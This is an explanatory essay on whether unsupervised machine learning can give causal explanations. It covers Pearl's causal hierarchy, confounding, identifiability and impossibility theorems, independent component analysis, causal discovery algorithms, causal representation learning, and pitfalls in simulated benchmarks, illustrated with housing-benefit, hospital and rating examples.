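# Can unsupervised learning give causal explanations? Patterns, causes and the contesting of decisions

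## Patterns, causes and two kinds of explanation

Unsupervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program fits a model to data without target labels. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, such as whether a borrower defaulted or whether a scan shows a tumour. An unsupervised method has only the records and can extract structure from them, such as which records resemble one another or which columns rise and fall together. Whether such structure can ever amount to a causal explanation depends first on the meanings of "causal" and "explanation", which are both fairly exact in this field.

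Most uses of unsupervised learning rely on four families of method. Clustering sorts records into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble records in other groups. Anomaly detection scores each record by how far it lies from the bulk of the data. Matrix factorisation approximates a large table, typically of users against films or products, by multiplying two much smaller ones. One holds a short list of numbers for each user, and the other holds a short list for each item. Representation learning turns raw material such as images or text into lists of numbers that other programs can use. The pretraining of language models, in which a model is trained to predict the next piece of text, is an example.

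Organisations then use these outputs to make decisions. An insurer may treat a cluster as a risk group and price it accordingly. A benefits office may send the claims with the highest anomaly scores to an investigator, and a streaming service may suggest the films whose numbers best match a user's. Someone affected by such a decision may well ask why it was made. They may want to know what in the input or the model produced the output, or they may be asking about the world, such as what made a claim unusual and whether that has anything to do with fraud. An answer that is correct for one of these questions can be wrong for the other.

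### Three kinds of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which the example of a headache can illustrate.

An association is a statistical dependence between variables in data collected by observation alone. In a thousand people's diaries, those who took aspirin on a given day would probably be more likely to have had a headache that day than those who took none. This association helps predict who has a headache, but it is not evidence that aspirin causes headaches, since the headaches came first.

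An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Here we ask what happens to my headache if I take an aspirin. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x. The two probabilities differ a good deal in the aspirin example.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. For example, I took an aspirin and my headache went away, and the counterfactual question is whether it would have gone away without the aspirin.

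People often confuse interventions with counterfactuals, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example that shows the difference. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly; you guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing heads is as good as guessing tails, so the interventional effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, the coin landed tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Even a randomised experiment generally does not settle counterfactual questions like this, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. People also ask this kind of question about decisions in their own cases.

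In Pearl's scheme, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Sales records show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, but they do not by themselves show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because earlier price rises may have happened in quite different circumstances. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places both unsupervised and supervised learning at the bottom level, association, so adding labels does not move a method to a higher level. It places reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and observes the results, one level up.

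### Graphs, equations and common causes

Answering an interventional question from observed data requires assumptions about what causes what. Researchers usually write these down as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. The graph has arrows from motivation to both enrolment and employment, and an arrow from enrolment to employment, which is the effect of interest. Motivation is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated.

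A confounder can make a useless programme look effective. Suppose half the jobseekers in a town are motivated, and 80% of them enrol, compared with 20% of the rest. Suppose also that 70% of the motivated and 30% of the others find work whether or not they enrol, so the programme has no effect. Then 62% of those who enrolled find work, compared with 38% of those who didn't. A pattern-finder would detect this 24-point gap, which is real but arises because more of those who enrolled were motivated.

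If someone has recorded motivation, the graph supplies a correction. With M for motivation, A for enrolment and Y for employment,

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σₘ P(Y | A = a, M = m) P(M = m).

The correction takes the employment rate within each motivation group and weights the groups by their share of the whole town instead of their share among the enrolled. That gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% with the programme and 50% without it. The correction depends on the graph being right, and Pearl points out that no pattern in the data could support or undermine the assumptions behind a graph of this shape. The analyst has to get those assumptions from somewhere other than the data.

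A structural causal model adds an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything outside the model. Here the equations are M = U₁, A = f(M, U₂) and Y = g(M, A, U₃), and the model also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms U. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. To set A to 1, for example, the analyst replaces A = f(M, U₂) with A = 1 and solves the equations again. For a counterfactual about one jobseeker, the analyst first restricts the noise terms to values that fit what happened to that person, then changes the equation. An analyst with a full structural model can therefore answer all three kinds of question. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) notes that data are almost never enough to single out one such model,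 a limit that theorems make precise.

An answer is identifiable when the data and assumptions single it out, so that no other answer fits them equally well. Without the motivation column, the town's records fit a programme that adds 24 points just as well as one that adds nothing. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the same point to unsupervised methods. They argue that these methods undoubtedly find structure, but that it is an open question under what conditions the structure is causally meaningful.

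### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Of everything discussed here, only the trained model is easy to intervene on. We can change one number in the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. This works however the model was trained, whether it is an anomaly detector fitted without labels or a credit scorer fitted on a million repaid loans. Counterfactuals are easy too, because a computer can process the same case again with everything else held fixed, while a person can't relive a day with one thing changed.

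*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) makes this formal by treating the trained model as the structural causal model of its own output. Its example is a rule that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. When all three features equal 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output, so x₁ is a cause of the output in the ordinary "but for" sense. Setting only x₂ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.5 and leaves the output unchanged. But x₁ is not sufficient by itself, because 0.4 is below the threshold. So even with a rule this simple, "the reason" for an output can mean a feature that was necessary or a set of features that was sufficient.

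Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe the limit of such findings most exactly. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that the algorithm receives as input. These inputs cause the output, so an analyst can work out how they do so without knowing the causal relations among the true features, and learns nothing about those relations in the process.

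Associations in the data can also affect an explanation when the question is only about the model. Many attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its input features, use Shapley values. These credit each feature with its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added, so the method needs values for the features not yet added. Janzing and colleagues take a function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, on data where the two are always equal and each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average. If the analyst fills in a missing feature with the value that usually accompanies the known one, x₂ receives a credit of ¼, half of the total, although the function never uses it. If the analyst draws the missing feature from its overall distribution, which amounts to an intervention on the input, x₁ gets the full ½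 and x₂ gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues hold that only the interventional version measures what the model does, but it requires running the function on combinations such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data.

Suppose a housing-benefit office runs an anomaly detector over its claims. One claimant declares a rent of 1,400 euros a month, while households of the same size mostly pay about 900. The claim's score passes the threshold, and the file goes to an investigator. An analyst changes only the rent, from 1,400 to 900, and runs the detector again, and the score drops below the threshold. So "you were flagged because of your rent" is true, and anyone with access to the system can check it.

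The detector's training data had no cases marked as fraud, so its score measures only rarity. The score therefore doesn't show that high rent points to fraud or that moving somewhere cheaper would settle the matter, although the claimant is likely to hear one or the other. The rent may be high because the claimant uses a wheelchair and few flats nearby have a lift. In that case disability is the cause in the world, and the form may have no box for it. Moving house can also change more than the rent entered on the form. A cheaper flat might be in another district, with a longer journey to work and a new landlord, and any of these changes could push the score back up.

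The last difficulty remains even when the model is accurate. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) considers a hypothetical model that correctly estimates a patient's risk of stroke at 15%. Changing one of the patient's features in reality may still change the others, and a model trained to predict from features as they naturally occur can't reliably predict what happens then. Loans are more complicated because the model's output partly determines the outcome. If the bank follows the model, the features that change the output also change who gets a loan, but they may not be the features that affect who repays it.

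The two kinds of cause can coincide. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) tries to connect them, but accepts that the effect of changing a model's input does not in general indicate causality in real life. If they did coincide for some model, a doctor could check its attributions against causes already known to medicine. In practice they can differ greatly. *FADO* (2026) describes an ordinary attribution analysis of data from a randomised marketing trial, which highlighted a feature that leaked the outcome. Such a feature predicts the outcome very well but gives no guidance on what to change.

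### What makes something an explanation

On Woodward's (1997) difference-making account, an explanation must show not only that an event was to be expected but also what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, and a clustering program could put all such men in one group. But the pills don't explain the outcome, because it would be the same without them.

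The "different" in Woodward's formula refers to interventions, and not every way of changing a variable counts as one. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. If someone reads the pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle's position will still be correlated with storms, even though a person moved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* therefore requires a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the variable in question. Setting the needle with a randomising device would meet this requirement, and the correlation with storms would then disappear.

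By this standard, the sentence about the rent explains the score, but it doesn't explain anything the claimant did. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) applies Woodward's account in this way, with the algorithm's output as the thing to explain. Some philosophers think that explanations can work without causes. Their examples include the mathematics that shows why magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical points, whatever their physical details. But that mathematics derives the similarity from features such as dimension and symmetry, whereas a cluster only shows that a similarity exists.

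Another school doubts that causes are needed at all. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the hope for a theory-free science that "lets the data speak", which successes such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold have encouraged. This hope is reasonable for many purposes. A barometer is a good guide to whether to take an umbrella, and a streaming service can succeed without knowing why people like what they like. Freiesleben and colleagues use Portuguese school records as an example. A one-variable linear model predicts mathematics grades with a mean squared error of 16.0, and a neural network using all the features reduces this to 8.9, though none of its weights represents anything about the pupils. They add that analysing such a network can reveal associations among the real variables, but not causes unless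 the analyst makes further assumptions. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, likewise warns that predictive accuracy does not guarantee a good explanation.

The same reasoning can justify an institution's use of an opaque model. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the standard test of reliability is the model's track record on cases held back from training, which it can pass whether or not anyone understands it. The test assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and it can mislead when they stop doing so or when the model has relied on a confounder. It also measures performance across many decisions, not whether the claimant's own decision was right. The claimant may want to contest the decision, which means demanding that the office revoke it because it was wrong, or may want recourse, which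 means finding out how to get a better decision in future. Contesting starts from the suspicion that the original decision was wrong, whereas recourse takes it as correct, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) observe in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

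## What theorems say data alone can and cannot reveal

Suppose an analyst has unlimited records with two columns, X and Y. Each column has mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance between them is 0.5, and their joint distribution is Gaussian, so a scatter plot shows a tilted oval cloud. At least three structural causal models could have produced these records:

- Forward: X is Gaussian with variance 1, and Y = 0.5X + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.75. The variance of Y is then 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.
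- Reversed: Y is Gaussian with variance 1, and X = 0.5Y + N, with the same kind of noise.
- Common cause: an unrecorded variable U is Gaussian with variance 1, and X and Y each equal √0.5 × U plus separate Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. Neither X nor Y affects the other.

Means, variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so all three models produce the same one. In each model, the expected Y for a record observed to have X = 2 is 1. Their predictions differ when someone sets X to 2 from outside. In the forward model, the expected Y is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the reversed model it is 0, because the intervention replaces the equation for X and leaves Y unchanged. It is also 0 in the common-cause model, because changing X does not affect U.

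Researchers call such models observationally equivalent. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that a regression of Y on X and a regression of X on Y fit data like these equally well, with the same likelihood and the same share of variance explained. The direction of the effect therefore can't be identified from these records. They note that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it, so a better algorithm can't make the direction identifiable.

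Their example of a model that lacks it is a simulated coin toss. A program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is at least 0. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 both give heads 69% of the time. A million tosses would give a very precise estimate of that probability but no evidence about which of the two pairs the program used.

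### From two columns to the causal hierarchy theorem

A third column can help by letting the analyst check which variables become independent once another is known. But even then, the direction of causation often remains open. For example, three people stand in a row, each holding a card with a 0 or a 1. The person on the left chooses by tossing a coin, the middle person copies that card, and the person on the right copies the middle card. Each copyist makes a mistake 10% of the time. If X, Z and Y are the cards from left to right, the causal graph is X → Z → Y.

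The records would look the same if the person on the right had tossed the coin and the copying had run from right to left, or if the person in the middle had tossed it and both neighbours had copied. In all three cases, X and Y agree 82% of the time and are independent once Z is known. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of reversed chains like these to show that independence patterns are not enough for causal conclusions. But if someone forces X to be 1, Y will be 1 with probability 82% when the copying runs from left to right, and 50% in the other two cases.

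Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. When there are no hidden common causes, two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that are not linked to each other. The three copying games link the same pairs and have no colliders, so they are equivalent.

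The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues covers all structural causal models, including those with hidden common causes. They say that a higher level of Pearl's scheme "collapses" to a lower one, for a given model, when every model that agrees with it on all lower-level facts also agrees with it on all higher-level ones. If interventions collapsed to associations, complete observational data would answer every question about interventions. They prove that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of being one of them.

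Ibeling and Icard (2021) also prove an even stronger result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, that this collapse never happens at the step from associations to interventions. For every model, a second model over the same recorded variables generates the same observational data but gives a different answer about some intervention. The proof has two cases. If the variables depend on one another, the second model can have one hidden common cause produce all the dependence, with no arrows between the recorded variables. If there is no dependence, the second model can contain an effect that happens not to show in the observational data.

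A hospital with four equally common types of patient illustrates the hidden effect. The hospital treats types A and B, and only A recovers. It leaves C and D untreated, and only C recovers. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so treatment and recovery are independent in the records. The treatment may well do nothing, but it is also possible that D would have recovered with it and that nobody else's outcome depends on it. In that case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The sign of an association can also mislead. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't, yet 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did.

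Observational data do set some limits. In the hospital's records, a quarter of all patients took the treatment and recovered, and a quarter took it and did not recover. The untreated half might all have recovered with treatment, or none of them might have. So if every patient had been treated, between 25% and 75% would have recovered, whatever the causal model.

A randomised trial would determine that rate but, as with the coin-flip bet, generally not the counterfactuals. Suppose half the patients in each arm of a trial recover. This would happen if half of all patients recover with or without the treatment and the rest never do, but also if half recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without the treatment in the second. There are exceptions, such as a system in which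 Y is always an exact copy of X, but the theorem shows that they are vanishingly rare.

The theorem concerns what follows from data when the analyst assumes almost nothing about the model, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking it as a general impossibility result for causal inference. In many of the best-known results in the field, added assumptions make it possible to draw causal conclusions from observational data.

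### Hidden factors

Many unsupervised methods also look for latent variables, such as the tastes behind a table of film ratings. An ambiguity arises here even before anyone asks which of these variables causes which.

Suppose viewers differ in their taste for action, a, and their taste for romance, r, which are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Viewers rate a film at 0.8a + 0.6r above its average. Define two blends, b = (a + r)/√2 and c = (a − r)/√2. Each has variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because b and c are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. The same rating can be written as about 0.99b + 0.14c. An analyst who sees only ratings therefore has no grounds for preferring one pair of factors to the other.

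Let s be a list of independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the data be x = As, where the matrix A holds the weights. For any rotation matrix Q, we can also write x = (AQᵀ)(Qs). The rotated factors Qs have the same distribution as s, and the covariance of the data is AAᵀ either way, so we cannot tell from the data whether the weights are A or AQᵀ. With ten columns of data and ten factors, A has 100 entries, but the data have only 55 distinct variances and covariances.

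The choice matters once someone treats the factors as causes. Raising a by one unit with r held fixed adds 0.8 to the rating, but raising b by one unit with c held fixed adds 0.99 and changes both tastes. The effect of "the first factor" therefore depends on the choice of rotation, which the data don't determine. This problem also affects the deconfounder, which uses fitted factors as stand-ins for unmeasured common causes. Hyvärinen and colleagues write that much of unsupervised deep learning has the same problem, because its models tend to start from independent Gaussian latent variables.

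Allowing the factors to combine nonlinearly makes the ambiguity much worse. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, studied the task of recovering independent sources from their mixture. They proved that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct families of them.

Independent "sources" are easy to construct from household records. Income and rent are associated, but we can replace each household's rent with its percentile among households on the same income. At every income the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of income, and we can still recover the original records from income and percentile together. We could equally keep rent and replace income with its percentile among households paying the same rent. The first analysis treats income as a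 basic source and the second treats rent as one, and we can't use independence to choose between them because both analyses produce independent sources.

The result assumes unrestricted mixing. Hyvarinen and Pajunen found that, in two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal (angle-preserving) and some further assumptions hold. Later work makes clear that the result also assumes the records are independent draws from one distribution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the model as seriously unidentifiable when the data have no temporal or similar structure.

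*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to "disentangled" representations, in which each learned number should track one real factor, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture. It proves that if two or more latent factors z are independent and have a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though each component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. One such function stretches each factor until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. This works for uniform factors as well as Gaussian ones.

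Suppose a program finds a representation that perfectly separates the factors z. The same images could have come from a model whose true factors are f(z), and the representation completely entangles those. The program receives only the images, so it would produce the same representation under either model and can't be right under both.

Locatello and colleagues prove this result only for independent factors, though they expect a similar one for dependent factors. They conclude that a method needs built-in preferences among solutions, and that those preferences must suit the data. They leave open whether the task is possible in practice, because real images may have structure that a method can exploit.

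### Colliders and the price of faithfulness

The PC algorithm infers causal directions from independence tests. It normally assumes that the causal graph has no cycles and that there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence.

To see how it works, take three facts about housing-benefit claimants: whether they need a flat with a lift (L), whether they work in the city centre (W), and whether their rent is high (R). Suppose that L and W are each true of 20% of claimants, independently, and that rent is high whenever at least one of them is true. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

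1. It links every pair of variables, without arrows.
2. It tests each pair for independence. L and W are independent, so it removes the link between them and notes that it did so without holding anything fixed.
3. It tests the remaining pairs again with the third variable held fixed. L and R are still dependent given W, and W and R are still dependent given L, so both links stay.
4. It looks at the remaining pattern L – R – W. If R were a cause of both, or a step on the way from one to the other, L and W would be dependent until R was held fixed. They were independent from the start, so R must be a collider, and the algorithm draws L → R ← W.

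The data also confirm this. Among claimants with high rent, 20% of those who work in the centre need a lift, compared with 100% of those who work elsewhere. Working in the centre and needing a lift are unrelated causes of high rent, but they become dependent when rent is held fixed.

If L and W had been dependent at first and independent given R, the algorithm would have returned L – R – W without arrows, as it would for the copying games. If all three links had remained, it would have returned an undirected triangle. So on three variables only the collider yields arrows. If hidden common causes are possible, even these arrows don't establish that L and W cause R, because one hidden variable could link L with R and another could link W with R. We can still conclude, if faithfulness holds, that rent causes neither L nor W.

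Faithfulness fails when effects cancel. Suppose raising X by one unit raises Z by 0.5, raising Z by one unit raises Y by 0.8, and X also directly lowers Y by 0.4. The total effect of X on Y is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0, so X and Y are uncorrelated if the noise is independent. The PC algorithm would then remove the link between X and Y, treat Z as a collider, and wrongly conclude that Y causes Z, when in fact Z causes Y.

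A theorem cited by Ibeling and Icard gives only limited reassurance about violations of faithfulness. It shows that, for any fixed graph, the parameter values that produce them have measure zero, but Ibeling and Icard note that not every "small" set of possibilities is equally safe to ignore. In a finite sample, an effect of 0.01 left over after cancellation looks much like zero. Some systems also produce cancellation by design. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature by heating more on cold days, so the heating may seem unrelated to the room's temperature.

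### Noise that is not Gaussian

The opening example was unsolvable partly because all its variables were Gaussian. The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) assumes linear effects, no cycles in the graph, no hidden common causes and at most one Gaussian noise term. Ibeling and Icard note that observational data determine the whole model under these conditions.

A case with four equally likely outcomes shows why. Let X and the noise N each be 1 or −1, independently of each other, and let Y = X + N. The analyst fits a straight line in each direction and checks whether the residual (what the line leaves over) is independent of the supposed cause. The best line has slope 1 for Y given X and slope ½ for X given Y.

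| X | N | Y | Residual if X causes Y (Y − X) | Residual if Y causes X (X − Y/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the forward direction, the residual is 1 or −1 equally often whatever X is. In the reverse direction, the residual is uncorrelated with Y, but it still depends on Y because it is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and never 0 when Y is 0. Under LiNGAM's assumptions, the analyst can therefore rule out the reverse direction. This check can't distinguish the two directions when the variables are Gaussian, because uncorrelated residuals are then independent in both. If the association came from a hidden common cause that affected X and Y linearly with non-Gaussian noise, both directions would fail the check, and the analyst would know that an assumption was wrong.

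The same table shows how non-Gaussianity can resolve the rotation problem. If X and N are two hidden sources, their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever the sum is 2 the difference must be 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the blend that restores independence, and recovers the sources up to their order and scale. The theorem behind it dates from the 1950s and assumes a linear, invertible mixture. Non-Gaussianity does not help with a nonlinear mixture, because a nonlinear function can give a variable any distribution, including a Gaussian one.

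### Variation and interventions

Observing the same sources under different conditions can also resolve the ambiguity. In the earlier example, the tastes for action (a) and romance (r) are Gaussian with variance 1. If the variance of a rises to 4 on weekends while that of r stays at 1, the blends b and c, which are uncorrelated on weekdays, have a weekend covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the original pair is then independent in both periods. If both variances rose to 4, the blends would stay uncorrelated and the weekend data would not help.

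Nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables extends this idea. The auxiliary variable is something the analyst observes for each record, such as its time or the place it came from. The sources must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. The mixing must stay the same. The analyst can also do without auxiliary variables by restricting the mixing, for instance by assuming each source affects only some of the measurements, in a suitable pattern.

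ICA assumes that the sources don't affect one another. Causal representation learning drops this assumption and tries to infer both the latent variables and the graph among them, usually with the help of interventions. A hard intervention cuts a latent variable off from its causes, and a soft one only changes how it depends on them. RNA interference, which dampens a gene's activity without disconnecting it from its regulators, is a soft intervention. Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, review what various kinds of data can determine under the conditions of each theorem:

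| Data | Mixing of latent variables | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| One hard intervention on each latent variable | Linear | The graph, and each variable up to scale |
| One soft intervention on each latent variable | Linear | Which variables are upstream of which, and each variable blended with its ancestors |
| Unmodified data and two different hard interventions on each latent variable | Nonlinear | The graph and the latent variables |
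| Unmodified data only | Linear | Groups of variables by their place in the causal order, but not the variables within a group |

Two of the early results, both published in 2023, assume that each latent variable gets its own intervention. In one, Buchholz and colleagues allow nonlinear mixing but assume a linear Gaussian model among the latent variables. They recover these variables by comparing the likelihoods of the data with and without interventions. In the other, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no particular form for the mixing or the causal effects, but for more than two variables their result uses pairs of hard interventions, and the analyst must know which datasets share a target.

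This last requirement is stronger than it may sound, because it assumes a lot of knowledge about variables nobody has observed. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when each intervention has a single target, knowing which interventions share a target amounts to knowing the targets themselves, apart from their names.

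Intervening on latent variables one at a time also requires a number of environments that grows in proportion to d, the number of latent variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show in *Beyond identifiability* that a number proportional to log d is enough when each intervention can target several variables, even if the analyst doesn't know which. For any two latent variables, the interventions must target the first but not the second in one environment, and the second but not the first in another. Four environments are enough for six variables, if we target each variable in a different pair of environments. Ten are enough for 252, if we target each in a different set of five.

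Lee and colleagues' result requires both the mixing and the causal effects to be linear. It also requires data without interventions, and a change that alters the variance of each latent variable's noise by a different ratio, much as the weekend did for action and romance. Under these conditions, their method recovers the graph, the latent variables and the intervention targets, up to names and scale, with guarantees for finite samples. They know of only one earlier error bound, which covers interventions on one variable at a time. That bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

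Ng and colleagues instead allow nearly any smooth, invertible mixing. The interventions can be hard or soft and can target one variable or several, and the targets can be unknown. Earlier work in this setting used second derivatives of the log-density, which show whether two latent variables are linked. These derivatives are the same whichever variable comes first, so they generally can't show the direction of every arrow. Third derivatives can, if each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. Ng and colleagues use them to recover the entire graph, given faithfulness and enough variation between environments. For a chain of three latent variables, the first of their two conditions on variation already requires nine environments.

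Even then, the method recovers each latent variable only up to mixing with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all its effects. If Z₁ causes Z₂ and Z₂ has no effects, the variable returned for Z₂ may be a mixture of both. The analyst would know that there is an arrow but could not be sure what the variable it points to represents. Ng and colleagues call such ambiguities minor. They are minor for recovering a graph, but may not be for someone who wants to name the affected variable.

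### Whether this is still unsupervised learning

None of these methods uses target labels, so they are unsupervised by the usual definition, but they do use information beyond the measurements. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists labels, domain indicators and time indicators among the auxiliary information that causal methods use. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which offers a common framework for many of these results, describes several of the settings as weakly supervised.

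Where the variation came from matters more. Observational data usually include time stamps, and an analyst who uses them to separate sources is still only observing. Data from several cities are also observational, but to treat the cities as environments the analyst must assume that they share the same variables, graph and mixing, which is already an assumption about how the data arose. When someone has knocked out genes or randomised what users see, the data come from the interventional level of Pearl's scheme. Positive results for such data are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because their interventional conclusions rest on interventional data.

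Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a housing-benefit office with one year of claims may be unable to separate financial hardship from the cost of living in a particular district. Claims from before and after a reform that changed rents in some districts might separate them, provided that the form still measured the same things. If the reform had always changed rents and incomes together, even those claims might not be enough to separate the two.

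### Whether the assumptions hold

Each positive result shows what data determine if they arose in a particular way. A proof can't establish that a given dataset did arise that way, and the data can only partly establish it. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if some sequence of tests with a fixed limit on false alarms is certain to detect it in the long run whenever it is true. Dependence between two variables is verifiable, but independence generally isn't, because a weak enough dependence can go undetected in any finite sample. Data can refute independence, but the PC algorithm has to accept it whenever it removes a link.

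The assumption of no hidden common cause is even harder to check. In the LiNGAM example, a hidden variable could produce the same records by picking one of the table's four rows at random and setting both X and Y to the values in that row. The forward check would still succeed and the residuals would still indicate that X causes Y, but setting X from outside would have no effect on Y. LiNGAM excludes this model by assumption, and no number of further records of X and Y could show that the assumption holds.

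Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test can verify a causal assumption strong enough to yield arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from observational and experimental data. This holds even if the analyst can run every conceivable experiment without limit and knows the order in which the variables arise.

Support for such assumptions has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. If the benefits office had allocated a rent supplement by lottery, it would know that no hidden trait of the claimants had decided who received it.

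## Tests in which the true causes are known

People who build a system know how its data arose, so they can check whether a method recovers the true causes. Computer simulations are the easiest such systems to build, but laboratory devices produce data more like ordinary data. For firms, patients or benefit claimants, researchers usually have to rely on expert opinion about the causes. Methods have tended to score best on simulations, partly because of how researchers simulate the data.

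### What simulations give away

Besides proving their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues tested how well unsupervised methods separate factors in practice, using seven image data sets whose factors are known. All six methods train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses an image into a few numbers (here ten) and the other rebuilds the image from them. Each method changes the training objective differently to encourage the ten numbers to track separate factors. With six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting, they trained 12,600 models across the seven data sets.

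The researchers then used the known factors to score how well each model had separated them. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. In many cases, a model with a poor setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of the seed.

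Some runs may well separate the real factors, but users can't tell which ones unless they already know the factors. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilds its images, showed no clear relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also used labels to choose a setting, then reused it with a new seed. On the same data set and with the same measure of separation, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure also changed. The images were simple, and all the models shared one architecture. But an extended version with over 14,000 models and eight data sets, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), kept the main conclusions.

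Causal discovery, which infers a graph over measured variables, seemed to do better. Around 2020, methods such as NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered simulated graphs with surprising accuracy. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) traced much of this success to the variables' variances.

In a simple simulated chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, X₁ is noise with variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus fresh noise with variance 1. The variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order. Researchers usually draw the effect sizes and noise levels at random, but variance still tends to increase along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues define "varsortability" as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which used common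 settings, while chance would give 0.5.

They then wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on those before it and drops the weak links. It matched the two leading methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every column to variance 1, the crude method did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered neither the true graph nor its Markov equivalence class. In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. Recording rent in cents instead of euros multiplies its variance by 10,000 but doesn't change what causes the rent. In a well-known set of real protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57.

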